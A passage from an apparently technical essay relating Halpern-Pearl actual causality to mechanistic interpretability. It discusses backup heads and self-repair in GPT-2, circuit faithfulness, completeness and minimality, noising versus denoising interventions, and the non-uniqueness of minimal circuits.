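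McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout as a general explanation in 2023 by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed each layer's attention or MLP output in turn on 1,209 factual prompts. When they did this at the middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit but lowered it less after the removal.

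Researchers have asked whether the component responsible for an output is the one that acted or the ones that would have compensated if it had not, and have suggested that Halpern's work on actual causality might help. In the two-head example, his 2015 definition selects the head that acted.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the frozen test on GPT-2 small's backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The correct name's lead averaged 2.57 across their prompts. Removing the three name movers reduced it to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by another 0.57, to about 1.72.

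Whether the name movers count as a cause therefore depends on how we define the outcome. If the outcome is that the model ranks "Mary" above "John", they don't count even when the backups are frozen, because "Mary" still leads. If the outcome is a lead of at least 2, they count only when the backups are frozen. These figures are averages, so the result for a single prompt may differ. To make the model rank "John" above "Mary", we would have to freeze or remove more of the network.

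Gong and colleagues also propose a way to find backups. They measure the effect of removing each head, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the eight known backups. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665.

They prove that methods of this second kind miss some differences between heads. Suppose we add a head $D$ to the two-head example that always writes 0. In the intact model, $B$ and $D$ have the same output, and removing either changes nothing. $B$ and $D$ differ only once $A$ is removed. The choice of heads to remove also matters. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40.

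Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups are dormant parts that switch on after ablation. They argue that these components were already working against a signal, and do so less when ablation removes it. A dormant part's response should stay flat until the amount of missing signal reaches some threshold. The researchers varied that amount in four language models and found that 68 of 81 downstream components responded roughly in proportion to it. Most of these components worked against the signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task also responded proportionally, and all seven worked against the signal.

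Deleting a component can't settle this dispute. If we replace $B$'s rule with $B = 3 - A$, the values stay the same both with $A$ intact and with $A$ removed, so Halpern's definition identifies the same causes. The rules differ only when $A$ is between its intact and removed values. When $A$ is 1.5, the total is 3 under the new rule but 1.5 under the old one. The evidence for proportional responses comes mostly from a single true-or-false task, but it agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that removing more name movers increased the backups' response.

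Both mechanisms can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one from Pythia-410M, a small language model. The paper reports that the backups' response grew with each removal, while heads that normally suppress copying almost completely stopped doing so.

Components also counteract each other when nothing has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed too. They didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

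This kind of correction makes large witness sets less reliable. Suppose one layer adds 10 to a logit and the next layer responds by subtracting 3. If we remove the first layer and let the second respond, the logit falls by 7. If we freeze the second layer, the logit falls by 10, because the second layer still subtracts 3. The direct effect then overstates how much the first layer contributed to the final answer.

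Not every behaviour has a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed the components they had identified as responsible for a model's handling of animacy, the distinction between living and nonliving things. They then used the same search method to look for a replacement, and in all four models it found almost nothing among the remaining connections that could do the job. The paper notes that a backup spread over many more connections could still exist.

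### Three tests for a circuit

A set of components that carries out some behavior is called a circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task contains 26 heads, including the backups. To evaluate it, they defined $F(C)$ as the average lead of the correct name when every head outside circuit $C$ has its averaged output. With $M$ for the whole model, they proposed three criteria:

1. *Faithfulness.* The circuit does about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
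2. *Completeness.* The two also respond alike to damage. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small.
3. *Minimality.* For every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of the others for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

In the two-head example, $A$ alone is a faithful circuit, since it scores 3, the same as the whole model. But it isn't complete. If we remove $A$ from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's score drops to 0, while $B$ keeps the model's score at 3. A circuit with both heads is faithful and complete. It is also minimal, because once $A$ is gone, removing $B$ lowers the score from 3 to 0.

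The minimality criterion has the same form as a Halpern-Pearl contingency. A component meets it if we can remove some other components so that it matters, even if it doesn't matter in the intact circuit. The removed components take values they didn't have on the actual prompt, so the criterion most closely matches the 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition, or the contingency sets of rows that researchers remove from databases.

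The Halpern-Pearl definitions, however, return the candidate to its actual value after changing the other variables. $B$'s actual value is 0, which can't restore the answer. Wang and colleagues' test instead lets $B$ react to the loss of $A$, so $B$ belongs to the circuit even though it contributed nothing in the actual run. Someone who wants to remove a behavior from a model needs to know about $B$, but someone who asks what produced one particular answer doesn't.

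The 26-head circuit scored well on faithfulness, with a gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's lead. But a simpler circuit without the backups had a gap of only 0.1, so a good faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit includes the backups. Every component's minimality score was at least 1% of the original lead, which is easy to reach when we can choose $K$ freely.

Completeness was the hardest test. The circuit's 26 heads alone have $2^{26} = 67{,}108{,}864$ subsets, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues sampled. They found no serious gaps with random sets or whole groups of similar heads, but when they searched for damaging sets one component at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The circuit and the model can therefore respond very differently to the same damage.

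### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that the usual counterfactual methods distort explanations of neural networks by missing redundant causes and encouraging false conclusions about causal chains.

The but-for test, applied to single components, can miss causes when neurons are redundant. Suppose two neurons can each push a third almost to its maximum on its own. Removing either has little effect, so a search that removes one neuron at a time misses both. Halpern's 2015 definition is also counterfactual, but it counts the two neurons together as a cause.

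The main difficulty is the number of combinations to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and the three name movers are only one of those sets. Mueller accepts that testing every combination is infeasible, but still concludes that counterfactual theories are the most practical choice for networks because they are so easy to intervene on. He recommends searching over sets step by step.

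He also says that simple ablation would find a component that preempts a backup, but not the backup itself. This is true only if the backup is partial. In the two-head example, removing either head alone changes nothing, so simple ablation finds neither.

Mueller points out that dependence isn't always transitive, as in the story of the patient whom a second dose would have killed. In a network, one neuron may strongly affect a second, which strongly affects the output, even though the first neuron barely affects the output.

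Dependence carries through a chain if every path runs through the middle variable and the first variable can produce every value the middle one can take. Mueller thinks single neurons and attention heads rarely meet these conditions, because many components influence each one and information can bypass it. All the information at a given layer passes through the residual stream, the running total of the components' outputs, but the stream is too coarse a unit to explain much.

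A circuit may therefore leave out how its own parts arise. In one published circuit for Pythia-70M, a component that continues numbered lists seemed to have no inputs. Mueller repeated the analysis with this component's activity as the outcome and found a chain from detectors for particular numbers, to detectors for lists of numbers, to detectors for increasing lists. He had changed the outcome being explained, and a different outcome can have different actual causes. Including every such chain would make a circuit unreadable, so he recommends keeping some of them and testing the circuit on varied data.

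Mueller argues that missing a few causes can matter even when there are many to search through, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the gaps systematic. If effects in networks are matters of degree, a redundant component should still show a small effect, but he answers that researchers usually apply a cutoff, which turns degrees back into yes or no.

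But he weakens his case on redundancy by conceding that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several components with the same effect usually add to each other, so removing one makes a measurable difference. The evidence for preemption is much stronger.

### Starting from a corrupted prompt

Mueller also suggests intervening in both directions. *Noising* starts with the normal prompt and replaces a component's output with its output on a corrupted prompt. *Denoising* starts with the corrupted prompt and restores the component's normal output.

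Suppose that neither head in the two-head example has a name to copy on the corrupted prompt, so both write 0 and $Y$ is 0. Noising $A$ has no effect, because $B$ steps in. Denoising $A$ raises $Y$ from 0 to 3. The gap between these results is an interaction, which Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define as

$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{normal}} - Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{noised}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}} = 3 - 3 - 3 + 0 = -3.$$

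The noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus this interaction (here, $0 = 3 - 3$). How much the interaction matters depends heavily on the corrupted prompt. When the normal and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the name task, when the corrupted prompt contained three random names, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

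Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement between noising and denoising to identify how components combine. If a later component needs both of two inputs (an AND gate), noising finds both, but denoising can't find them one at a time. If either input is enough (an OR gate), denoising finds both, but noising can't find them one at a time. They run both methods and sort the connections by which method finds them. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary.

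This mostly answers Mueller's worry about causes that act at the same time, but it can still miss a silent backup. $B$ writes 0 on both prompts, so replacing one output with the other changes nothing. Mueller also recommends injecting high activity into inactive components, and setting $B$ to 3 would reveal it. But this test would also pick out any other head that is set to an output favoring "Mary", even if the head never has that output on such prompts. The same problem arises in the example where A loads a gun that nobody fires.

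### Many minimal circuits

Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit must include every connection in an AND gate but only one from each OR gate, and it can be any of them. A network with ten two-way OR gates therefore has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally small faithful circuits.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether a network's behavior has only one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every possible explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites work that found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, including a very sparse one in which no single connection was indispensable.

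Under Halpern's 2015 definition, it is normal for an outcome to have several minimal causes, as the 462 causes of a unanimous vote show. This becomes a problem when researchers find one circuit and present it as the mechanism. Without a minimality requirement, even more circuits are valid, because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, adding a variable that contributes nothing to the output gives another valid circuit. The paper still doesn't require minimality, because Adolfi and colleagues showed in 2025 that finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable.

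A minimal circuit is easier to find if adding components to a working circuit can never break it, a property called monotonicity. We can then start with the whole model, try removing each component once, and keep only those we can't do without. For 144 heads, this takes 144 tests, and no smaller part of the resulting circuit would work by itself, though there may still be a smaller circuit elsewhere in the model. Without monotonicity, the resulting circuit could contain a smaller working one, and to rule that out we might have to check an astronomical number of subsets.

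Real models don't always have this property. On the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small reduced the lead by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit reduced it by about 4.7. The model therefore did worse with the other 118 heads working than with none.

### Where a component doesn't matter

The circuit criteria average over prompts, which can hide a component that matters only occasionally. If removing a head lowers the lead by 3 on one prompt in 100 and has no effect on the rest, the average drop is 0.03, less than 1% of the lead that Wang and colleagues measured. The average doesn't show which prompts depend on the head.

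A functional definition would show which parts of a network matter for which inputs. FAC divides states into regions and identifies the variables that matter in each. For a network, it could give the explanation "when the sentence mentions two people, the answer depends only on head $A$". A developer would then know that the other heads are irrelevant for those inputs.

In the two-head example, FAC gives sensible answers if we consider just the intact run and the run without $A$. $A$ is the only cause in the intact run, and $B$ is the only cause in the run without $A$.

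Work on provable circuits comes close to this idea. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits with guarantees that hold for a continuous region of inputs and a continuous range of replacement values, instead of a sample of each. It also describes several forms of minimality and how they relate to monotonicity. Such a guarantee specifies where we can ignore the components outside the circuit. FAC, by contrast, finds its regions by minimizing an objective over all states, and the variables named in each region must also be able to change the outcome.

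Researchers have begun to apply formal definitions of actual cause to neural networks. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* uses Halpern's 2015 definition, partly because that definition handles preemption better than earlier versions and is easier to compute. However, it looks for causes in the network's inputs. Chuck and colleagues tested FAC on small logical examples, simulated objects and a video game, but not on the internal parts of a network.

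The learning algorithm JACI would need changes before anyone could use it to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. Its masks can reveal the answer, and it has no witness sets, which matter here because an early head in a transformer can suppress a later one within a single run.
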